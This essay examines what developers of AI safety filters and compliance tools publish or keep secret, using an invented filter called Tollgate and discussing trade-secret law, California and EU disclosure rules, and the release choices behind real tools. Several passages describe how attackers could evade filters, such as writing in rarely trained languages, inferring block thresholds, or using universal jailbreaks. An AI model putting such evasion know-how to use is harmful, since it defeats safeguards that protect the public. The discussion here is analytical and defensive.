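# Publishing the method, keeping the product closed: trade secrets and scientific openness in AI safety and compliance tools

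## What a developer can publish about a safety tool and what it can keep

A safety tool is software meant to prevent, detect or measure harm from an AI system. Examples include content filters, watermarks for machine-written text and programs that monitor automated agents. A compliance tool is software that an organisation uses to meet a legal or institutional rule, or to produce evidence under one. Age estimators on websites and the scoring programs that forensic laboratories use in court cases are both examples. Developers of both kinds of tool often publish a description of how a tool works but keep the running software closed, which is known as selective disclosure. Many legal systems support this by protecting trade secrets, which are, roughly, information that has value because others lack it and that its holder takes care to keep secret.

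Here, "method" means a description of how a tool works that is detailed enough for others to discuss and criticise. "Product" means the running tool and everything that makes it run, including code, data, settings, keys and later updates.

### An invented filter and its layers

Suppose a company sells a filter called Tollgate to businesses that run chatbots, meant to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. Tollgate checks every request before it reaches the chatbot. A small language model scores the request from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more it resembles something the company's written policy forbids. Tollgate blocks requests that score 0.7 or above and passes the rest to the chatbot. It also signs each verdict with a secret cryptographic key, so that the chatbot's server can reject forged verdicts. The company reports that Tollgate blocks 95% of the forbidden requests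 in its test set and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

To train the model, the company first wrote the policy, then used a larger language model to generate thousands of labelled examples of allowed and prohibited requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a real filter built this way. Its developers wrote rules in ordinary language for permitted and restricted content and derived the labelled training data from them. The same data could then train different kinds of classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar filter, whose developers settled the written policy before generating any training examples. Their policy also lists legitimate contexts to leave alone, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. Because the policy, data and classifier are separate in such a design, a developer can publish one and withhold another.

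The table lists the layers of Tollgate, and almost any safety tool has the same ones. A threat model describes which attackers a tool should withstand and which it does not try to stop. Pseudocode is a step-by-step outline that a programmer can follow but a computer cannot run. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. "In confidence" means the company shows the layer to chosen outsiders who promise not to pass it on.

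| Layer | What a reader gains | Who else could gain | Tollgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | Knowledge of which harms and attackers the filter covers | Attackers, who learn what it does not cover | Public |
| Written policy | A line to dispute, and a way to predict blocks | People who word a request to fall just inside the line | Public |
| Method | Enough to judge whether the idea could work | Rivals, who can adopt it | Public |
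| Pseudocode | The order of the steps, for an attempt at rebuilding | Rivals, who save design time | Public |
| Training data | A chance to find missing languages and wrong labels | Rivals, who save the cost of making it; attackers, who see the same gaps | Secret |
| Code | A chance to find bugs and departures from the pseudocode | Rivals and attackers | In confidence |
| Weights | The exact model, to run and test at will | Attackers, who can rehearse in private without limit | Secret |
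| Thresholds | The setting to which the error rates belong | Attackers, who learn what score to stay under | In confidence |
| Keys | Next to nothing | Forgers of verdicts | Secret |
| Test results | A basis for comparing filters | Attackers, who learn the weak categories | Headline rates public, the rest in confidence |
| Operating logs | Error rates on real traffic | Anyone who wants users' private requests, or a record of which attacks worked | In confidence |

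The third column combines two different worries, rivals and attackers, and an outsider often cannot tell which one led a developer to withhold something. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards to protect "intellectual property or safety", so a reader who finds a passage missing knows only that one of the two applied. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their training data, but note that doing so can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

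*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure to outside evaluators, which a developer could use to rank the layers by risk. At the lowest level, the developer lists its safeguards. At the middle level, it adds the architecture of its filters, their thresholds and their measured error rates. The top level includes the classifiers and the datasets used for safety training, among them collections of hostile prompts, which would help an attacker most if they leaked. The ordering is plausible, but it rests on earlier literature and conversations with experts, not on measurements of how much an attacker gains from knowing, say, a threshold.

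A second paper with the same first author, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), instead separates training practices that shape how a model behaves from safeguards that catch particular violations. It argues that describing the training practices will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but that details of a classifier or monitoring setup might. For safeguards, it suggests publishing a high-level or redacted account and giving the details to trusted third parties. Tollgate's company discloses more than this, since pseudocode goes well beyond a high-level account.

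Publishing the policy helps people understand a filter's decisions, but only partly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, reports a complaint from software developers who build on other people's filters that it is often unclear why a filter blocks a given input or output. A written policy shows them what the company intended to block, but the trained model only approximates that intention. The policy would not explain, for example, why a chemistry teacher's harmless question scored 0.74.

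Tollgate's two published rates hold only at a threshold of 0.7. At a higher threshold, the filter wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more forbidden ones, so an error rate means little without its threshold. If a customer handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden, Tollgate at its published rates blocks 95 of the 100, along with about 5,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are therefore forbidden. A reader cannot calculate that percentage from the published rates alone, because it also depends on how rare forbidden requests are, which can be learned only from the logs.

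### Three claims about one product

When the company publishes a paper on Tollgate and then sells the filter, it makes three claims to the public, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The soundness claim is that the method would work if built as described. The conformity claim is that the product follows the published method. The performance claim is that the version of Tollgate now in use reaches the stated 95% and 0.5%.

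A product may not follow the published method, even when that method is sound. To save money, for example, engineers might ship a model a tenth of the size that the paper describes and leave out the harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The product's error rates would then be worse than advertised.

Now suppose the engineers follow the paper exactly, but all the training examples it specifies are in English. The tool then misses requests in Swahili, and its catch rate for customers in Nairobi is far below 95%. Only the claim that the product conforms to the paper is still true. This flaw is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data.

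A product can also perform as claimed even if its published method does not work. The engineers notice the Swahili problem and, without saying anything publicly, add a translation step and a night shift of human reviewers. Tollgate now reaches its performance figures, but the published method still does not work and the product no longer follows it.

Soundness and conformity together do not guarantee performance, because a published method rarely determines everything that affects the result. A customer may raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 after complaints. Attackers may find a new way of phrasing requests a month after launch. The company may also retrain the model on fresh data by the same recipe and get a worse model.

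Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Specialists can assess soundness by reading the paper, debating it and trying to build what it describes. To assess conformity, somebody has to compare the product with the paper, which normally requires seeing inside the product or using some technical substitute. Performance must be measured on the version that customers use. Black-box testing, in which a tester sends requests and sees only the responses, can help assess performance but reveals little about conformity, because a tester outside the company would have no way of knowing about the night shift.

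### What publishing a method is not

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. With open weights, people can download the trained model but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, usually not the training code or the datasets, and the licence is sometimes restrictive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source.

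Open weights and a published method let outsiders check different things about a filter. Anyone who downloads an open-weight filter can measure its performance, even if its makers never explained how they trained it. With Tollgate, an outsider can judge the published method but can't test the model in private. *HaloGuard 1.0* provides both the weights and an account of the method. Even then, a customer who uses a hosted copy of an open filter has to trust that the host is running the published weights.

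A patent also makes a description of the invention public, and in return the holder can stop others from using the invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application. A research paper alone gives no such right, so rivals are free to build what it describes. The company behind Tollgate could patent its scoring procedure and still keep the training data and weights secret.

Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer can show a few people a great deal about a tool, while the public sees their conclusions at most. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list the usual precautions, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire and records of which files an evaluator opened. Evaluators with such access can find real faults. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their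 classifiers, and the testers found universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

### Reproduction and replication

Scientists traditionally settle doubts about a published result by trying to obtain it again, through reproduction or replication. In a reproduction, a different team gets the same result using the original code and data. In a replication, a different team rebuilds the method with its own code, and often its own data, and gets results that agree with the original. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) adapts these definitions from the guidelines of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. Its survey of 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning found few attempts to rebuild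 published methods from scratch, which is slow and laborious.

Other authors use the words differently, and some swap them. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) records a 2011 definition that reserves "replicability" for regenerating results from the original code and data. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on an initiative at the NeurIPS conference, replicable work applies the same analysis to different data, and rewriting the code but keeping the same data tests whether the work is "robust". So when a company announces that outsiders have replicated its filter, readers need to know whose code and data the outsiders used.

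Nobody outside the company can reproduce Tollgate's results, because even the evaluators who see the code in confidence lack the training data. But anyone with the paper, some computing power and a few months can try to replicate them by rebuilding the filter. A success would support the soundness claim but not the other two, since the rebuilt filter is not the one on sale. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the method does not work or that the paper left out an important detail.

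### How much developers reveal in practice

Tollgate's company publishes more than many real companies do. Bengio and colleagues write that developers of general-purpose AI differ widely in what they share about their safeguards, and that it is not publicly known how much the most advanced models depend on some techniques, such as using AI to help human raters judge complicated answers during training. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks are also limited so far, partly because so little information is public.

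*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. For models from the first half of 2025, eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had added to their main model after its initial training, and five explained which risk each safeguard addressed. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published any evaluation of how well the safeguards worked, and none released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat such an evaluation. The average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but that drop exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies.

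Security explains some of this reluctance to disclose, but probably not all of it. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, though one might expect them to be most cautious about that subject. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators.

The gaps limit what researchers can study. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out independent replication for almost everyone, so researchers can study a safeguard trained into such a model only as far as its developer allows. A separate filter is much cheaper to rebuild, so missing details are likely to be a bigger obstacle than money. Training data is the most awkward omission. Experiments have shown that removing dangerous material from the data can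 keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, but researchers mostly have to rely on what a company chooses to tell them about whether it does this and how thoroughly.

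## What trade secret law protects and what disclosure laws let companies withhold

A developer that keeps its code or training data secret usually relies on trade secret law, because copyright and patents offer weak protection. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the idea behind it, so a rival may write new code that does the same job. In the United States, software patents have been harder to get since 2014, when the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Partly because of these limits, trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

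### The elements of a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court to protect trade secrets, which are defined in 18 U.S.C. 1839. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, and the statute's examples include methods, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

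EU Directive 2016/943 sets much the same test. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Secrecy is judged by what is known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, so a technique familiar to every filter engineer is not secret, even if nobody else has heard of it. The directive expressly covers a secret combination of well-known parts, and American courts have reached the same result.

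Neither test requires a secret to be clever or new. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work among the things an AI company could protect. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability might qualify. But specific details are easier to defend than general descriptions, which give a competitor less to copy. No office registers trade secrets or examines them in advance, so a company can treat something as a trade secret for years before a court considers whether it is one.

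The right is also narrower than ownership, because it protects only against people who obtain, use or reveal the secret wrongfully, for example by theft, bribery or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A rival that develops the same filter through its own research may sell it. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, is generally lawful too. The EU directive permits people to observe, study, take apart and test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their hands, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

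Software contracts often forbid reverse engineering. A customer who has agreed not to probe Tollgate, the hypothetical filter, may be liable for doing so even if a stranger would not be. The law on automated copying is less settled. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to extract a large part of a database through a public website could be improper, even though any visitor could look up single entries. By analogy, the reverse engineering rule might not protect a rival that sent Tollgate ten million requests and trained an imitation on the verdicts.

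### Tollgate after its paper appears

Publication ends secrecy only for what the company publishes. If the paper discloses that Tollgate's training data mixes forbidden requests, harmless requests that resemble them and everyday conversation, those three categories become public. The proportions can remain a trade secret if they affect the result and competitors do not know them.

A paper can also weaken the protection of secrets it never mentions by making them easy to infer. If Tollgate returned a score with every verdict, a customer could soon find the threshold by seeing what score triggers a block. A court might then decide that the threshold was readily ascertainable. The threshold is harder to recover if customers see only "blocked" or "passed".

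The table applies the test to each layer of the filter.

| Layer | Trade secret after the paper? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, policy, method, pseudocode | No | The company has published them |
| Training data | Probably | A rival could make similar data from the paper, but would have to pay to generate and check it |
| Code | Yes, beyond what the pseudocode reveals | Outsiders who see it have promised confidentiality |
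| Weights | Yes | Nobody can derive them from the paper |
| Thresholds | Uncertain | It depends on how easily customers can infer them |
| Keys | Doubtful | They prevent forgery but give no obvious edge over competitors |
| Test results | Headline rates no, the rest probably | A list of weak categories would help a rival improve its own filter |
| Operating logs | Probably | Records of real attacks are costly to collect |

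American courts have disagreed about whether passwords can be trade secrets, and the same question applies to cryptographic keys. This uncertainty matters little in practice because computer crime laws cover most ways of stealing a key.

A company that publishes its method gives up trade secret rights in the layers that bear on soundness but keeps most of its rights in those that bear on conformity and performance. Trade secret law does not require the company to supply evidence of conformity or performance, however much it says in public about its product.

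### Patents and defensive publication

A patent requires fuller disclosure than a research paper does. US law requires the applicant to describe the invention clearly enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, and European law has an equivalent rule. The patent holder can then stop others from using the invention even if they developed it independently, which a trade secret owner cannot do. If Tollgate's company patented its scoring procedure but left out a necessary step, a competitor could ask a court to invalidate the patent, whereas leaving the same step out of a paper carries no legal penalty.

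This makes a patent only slightly better evidence of soundness. Patent examiners read applications but do not normally build the inventions described in them. Applicants do not have to disclose source code if a skilled programmer could write it from the description, and a patent does not guarantee that a product on sale uses the patented method.

Publishing a method can prevent a company from patenting it later. In the United States, an inventor can still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing. In Europe, the inventor's own paper normally makes the invention no longer new enough to patent, so Tollgate's company would have to apply there before its paper came out.

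Some companies publish a method so that nobody can patent it, a tactic called defensive publication. Once Tollgate's scoring procedure is public, a rival that files later cannot claim it as new. If the company had kept the procedure secret, a rival might have invented it independently and patented it. A defensive publication blocks patents only on what it describes, which gives companies a reason to explain the method in detail but not to release the weights or the data.

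### California's redaction clause

Disclosure laws can require companies to publish some of what they would otherwise withhold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on AI safety disclosure. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

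Section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code allows developers to redact these documents, that is, to remove passages before publication. A redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect US national security
- to comply with federal or state law

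The developer must say in the published version what kind of information each redaction removes and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a large chatbot developer uses Tollgate and removes the threshold from its published framework. Under this rule, it might write that it has withheld a numerical setting because attackers could use it. Readers would then know that the developer was worried about attackers, not rivals. But the law does not say how specific the justification must be, so a developer could try a single phrase such as "commercially sensitive testing details", which readers could not verify.

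The framework requirement also lets developers withhold information without redacting it. They have to describe their approach, but they only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that writes in general terms from the start has no redactions to justify, so a document without redactions may still be incomplete.

Suppliers such as Tollgate's company face an additional problem because the clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", and a supplier's secrets don't belong to the developer. Martinez, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, suggests that a developer might still redact them because it has to comply with other laws. It is unclear how widely that argument applies. The developer may break its contract with the supplier if it redacts too little, and it risks a state penalty if it redacts too much.

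SB 53 does more to support a developer's claim that it follows its framework than to give the public access to details. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises a filter in front of every public chatbot, a developer that leaves one out could face a penalty.

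The omission is harder to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the authorities. Its five-year retention rule also preserves evidence, but this helps only if someone has a reason to open an investigation.

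State officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and those reports are exempt from public records requests. Martinez notes that the right to redact applies to published documents, so developers presumably cannot use it to remove trade secrets from what they send the state. But these reports are only summaries, and the law does not require developers to submit unredacted versions of their public documents.

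### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also exempts trade secrets from publication. The draft that Hattingh examined in September 2025 allowed state authorities to request an unredacted copy of a developer's safety protocol, but it did not require them to do so or specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and their amendments rewrote much of the draft, so the draft's access provisions are not a reliable guide to the final law.

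SB 53 lets a company remove a secret before anyone outside sees the document, whereas the EU's AI Act relies more on confidential disclosure to officials. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training content, but the act's preamble allows for trade secrets and favours broad coverage over technical detail. Article 78 requires the authorities to request only what they strictly need and to protect the confidential information they receive, including source code.

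Officials can therefore check a claim that the public cannot, if they ask for the right documents and have staff who can understand them. The public still has to trust their conclusion. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to know whether a filter works in Swahili cannot consult the documentation held in Brussels.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the conflict between trade secrets and the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her finances as inadequate. She asked the credit agency for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

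The court ruled that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every computing step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Austrian law had generally denied access when an explanation would endanger a trade secret. The court rejected that automatic exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

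This matters more for compliance tools than for filters like Tollgate. A blocked chatbot request will rarely affect someone seriously enough to trigger the rule, but a risk score that leads to a refused loan may well. Because the duty covers the method "actually applied", a company cannot satisfy it by pointing to a published paper if its running system works differently. The ruling gives affected people a limited right to evidence about the product, and only about their own case.

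### The dispute over California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, has no exemption for trade secrets. Developers of generative AI systems, which produce content such as text or images, must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. It applies to systems released since 2022. The law would probably not cover Tollgate, because the filter produces scores rather than content, but it would cover the chatbots that Tollgate protects.

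Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The first argument relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case that treated trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given pesticide data to a federal agency under a statute that promised confidentiality, and the court held that the government could not later publish those data without paying. Data that Monsanto submitted after the rules changed did not get this protection. A company's claim therefore depends heavily on what it could reasonably expect when it developed or handed over the information.

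xAI therefore has a better argument about its older models than about new ones, because AB 2013 also applies to systems that companies built before the law existed. However, Hattingh (2026) doubts the claim in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering technique. Hattingh also thinks xAI had little reason to assume that a young industry would remain unregulated.

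On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but that was not enough to block the law.

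The legal test thus worked against a company that had asserted secrecy in general terms. To prove that it has a trade secret, a company must identify the secret, though courts can let it do so in a sealed filing. A company that redacts information under SB 53 doesn't have to meet a comparable demand unless the state brings a case.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments in the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled by November 28. xAI told the court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that xAI had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. One judge pressed the state's lawyer on the limits of the state's power to demand information. The lower court has paused the main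 case during the appeal, and the duty to publish remains in effect.

Other companies have complied, some with little detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as short and high-level, and quotes a sentence from it saying only that the company also uses synthetic data. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the state accepts disclosures like that, xAI will find it much harder to claim that compliance destroys valuable secrets. The public would also learn very little from the law.

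### Whether companies can withhold too much

Critics of redaction clauses worry about both false and genuine claims of secrecy. Hattingh argues that the definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can often make an arguable case for redacting something it wants to hide for other reasons. Companies have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and software used in criminal sentencing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* adds that outsiders cannot verify such a claim without some disclosure, which the claim itself prevents.

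Redacting a genuine trade secret can damage a safety document just as much. Suppose Tollgate's company invented a cheap, effective filter test that any competitor could copy from a one-sentence description. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge the test behind the 95% figure.

Hattingh proposes two changes. First, developers could not redact trade secrets that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still redact on other grounds, such as public safety. Second, developers would submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims. Hattingh made these arguments about incentives and legal design when SB 53 and its counterparts were still bills, and they do not show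 how often companies redact without good reason.

Defenders of the clauses can point to the trouble over AB 2013. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's exemptions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of constitutional claims over trade secrets, but concedes that they may undercut transparency. Hattingh agrees that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from such challenges, partly because of the exemptions and partly because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public interest than informing consumers about training data. A right to redact may also improve what companies write, because a developer that can remove one number has less reason to make the surrounding page vague, and readers can at least see that something was removed.

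*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which inspired SB 53, proposed a "trust but verify" approach that combined published information with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still defended letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It says California still has to choose how detailed frameworks should be and must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives SB 53 reports.

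There are strong reasons to let companies keep some secrets, but they don't justify leaving redactions unreviewed. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows that a court or regulator can examine a disputed secret without making it public. A similar review in California would need staff with technical knowledge, and companies would have to trust the state to prevent leaks. These are real burdens, but modest compared with those of publishing everything.

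Delaying stricter disclosure rules can also make them harder to defend in court. In 2002, a US appeals court struck down a law that would have let Massachusetts publish cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had long been allowed to keep them secret. Hattingh fears that unqualified exemptions will lead AI companies to expect similar secrecy, giving them a stronger constitutional claim against any stricter law that follows.

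## How developers decide what to publish

Trade secret law lets a developer withhold almost any layer of a tool, and disclosure laws compel it to publish only a few, so developers make most publishing decisions themselves. The company behind Tollgate, the invented filter, has to decide separately whether to publish the pseudocode, the code, the weights and the thresholds, because each brings different gains and risks.

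Publishing can improve a company's reputation with customers and help it recruit researchers, many of whom want to publish their work. Other companies may adopt the method, and outsiders may find errors that the company missed. But publishing also brings risks from rivals and attackers, and it creates support work, because people who download code ask for help and expect updates. It carries legal risks too, since published training data may prompt copyright or privacy claims, and customers and regulators can hold the product to a detailed description.

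Publishing Tollgate's pseudocode gives the company most of the benefit to reputation and recruitment, with nothing to maintain. Releasing the code might also bring useful bug reports, but it would create support work and make copying easier. Releasing the weights would let a rival run the same filter the next day. A company that is unsure has a reason to wait, because it can release more later but can't take back what it has released.

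### What embedded Linux companies revealed

Some of the best data on such choices come from another industry. Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) examines companies that adapt Linux, the open-source operating system, for devices such as network routers and machine controls. Linux's licence, the GPL, requires a company that distributes a modified version to offer the source code to whoever receives it, but not to anyone else. *Patterns of Free Revealing*, an earlier paper on the same survey, found that companies routinely protected their work in various ways while complying with the licence, so they could choose how much to reveal.

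The data came from an online questionnaire, which Henkel and Tins (2004) describe in detail in *Munich/MIT Survey*. They advertised it on websites and mailing lists and received 268 valid responses between November 2003 and March 2004. Nearly three quarters of the respondents worked for companies, mostly device manufacturers and specialist software firms, and the rest were hobbyists or worked at universities and other non-profit research organisations. They asked respondents to estimate how much of its code their organisation freely revealed, considering only code that others could use.

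Companies revealed 49% on average, but answers ranged from 1% to 100%. Specialist software firms averaged 57.5% and manufacturers 45.5%, even though software was the specialists' main product.

The table shows how many company respondents agreed with some of the reasons for revealing code.

| Reason for revealing code | Software firms | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| The GPL requires it | 66% | 65% |
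| Others fix bugs and reveal the fixes | 63% | 60% |
| The company wants to appear a good member of the community | 62% | 59% |
| Others develop the code further | 60% | 58% |
| Good code improves the company's technical reputation | 60% | 45% |
| Maintenance costs fall once the code joins the standard version | 53% | 59% |
| The company's own work should quickly become the standard | 38% | 30% |
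| Comments on the code help identify potential employees | 20% | 12% |

Practical help from outsiders ranked well above setting a standard or finding staff. But the question about staff covered only spotting talent among people who commented on the code. It left out attracting applicants, which is probably the more important effect for an AI company that publishes research.

Among the software firms, about 64% of respondents said an important or very important reason for secrecy was that customers who had commissioned software wanted it kept private. Fewer gave that rating to losing a competitive advantage (55%), customers having less reason to pay (37%), or the cost of supporting released code (20%). A company like Tollgate's could face the same demand from a bank that orders a custom filter and does not want competing banks to have it.

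Customers can also push companies to disclose more. LinuxDevices' summary of survey results, *Munich/MIT Survey*, reports that 12 of 13 respondents from component manufacturers had seen their company reveal more code since 2000. Buyers were pressing these companies for the source code of drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) found that customer demand had started the change. Some component makers then learned that openness was good for business, and eventually they competed on it. If large buyers of safety tools made similar demands, they might get more disclosure than a statute does.

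At the companies studied in *Champions of revealing* (Henkel, 2009), much of what was revealed depended on individual engineers, and the most common answer to a question about company policy was that there was no official one. More than 90% of the developers thought it fair to give something back to the community, so Henkel checked whether some gave away their employers' secrets on principle. The interviews and survey data showed no sign of commercially harmful revealing.

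A conference version of *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* concluded that the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the drawbacks if companies deliberately choose what to reveal. This conclusion applies only partly to safety tools. The respondents were volunteers, more than a third of company respondents skipped the question about how much code they revealed, and the licence required some of the openness. More importantly, router drivers are unlikely to be used to hurt anyone, so the study helps explain copying, maintenance and reputation but not misuse.

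### Seven release decisions

The developers of the seven safety tools in the next table differ widely in what they publish. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, are filters for chatbots. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and SynthID-Image add hidden marks to AI-generated text and images. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of language models that check content against a written policy. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ reduce an image to a short digital fingerprint that platforms can use to recognise copies of known abuse images.

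| Tool | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Training method, rules, test results | Weights, training data, some details of the method | Security of the system |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | Architecture, scoring formula, test results | Weights, training data, the threshold between its two stages | None in the main text |
| SynthID-Text (2024) | Full algorithm, working code, some test data | Google's own keys | Code: wider use by other developers. Keys: others could copy the mark |
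| SynthID-Image (2025) | General design, threat models, test results | The trained models | No direct reason |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | Weights, test results | Training data | Developers can apply their own policies |
| PhotoDNA (2009) | General explanation | Full algorithm and code | Defenders of the secrecy cite evasion by offenders |
| PDQ (2019) | Algorithm and code | Meta's collections of fingerprints | Smaller companies can use it, and companies can exchange fingerprints |

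Anthropic published a lot about what its filters look for. *Constitutional Classifiers* refers readers to one appendix for the full set of rules and another for the prompt templates. It reports that a chatbot with the filters refused more than 95% of a test set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A footnote says the paper omits certain details "to preserve system security". The paper does not identify these details, so readers cannot tell whether someone would need them to rebuild the filters.

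*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives more exact information about a more complex system. A small program called a probe reads the chatbot's internal activity during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

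The paper gives the formula to two decimal places but not the threshold. Revealing the formula doesn't give away the product, because the probe works only on the internal activity of Anthropic's own model. Anthropic loses some of its head start because a rival can borrow the idea, but the rival still has to train a new probe for its own chatbot.

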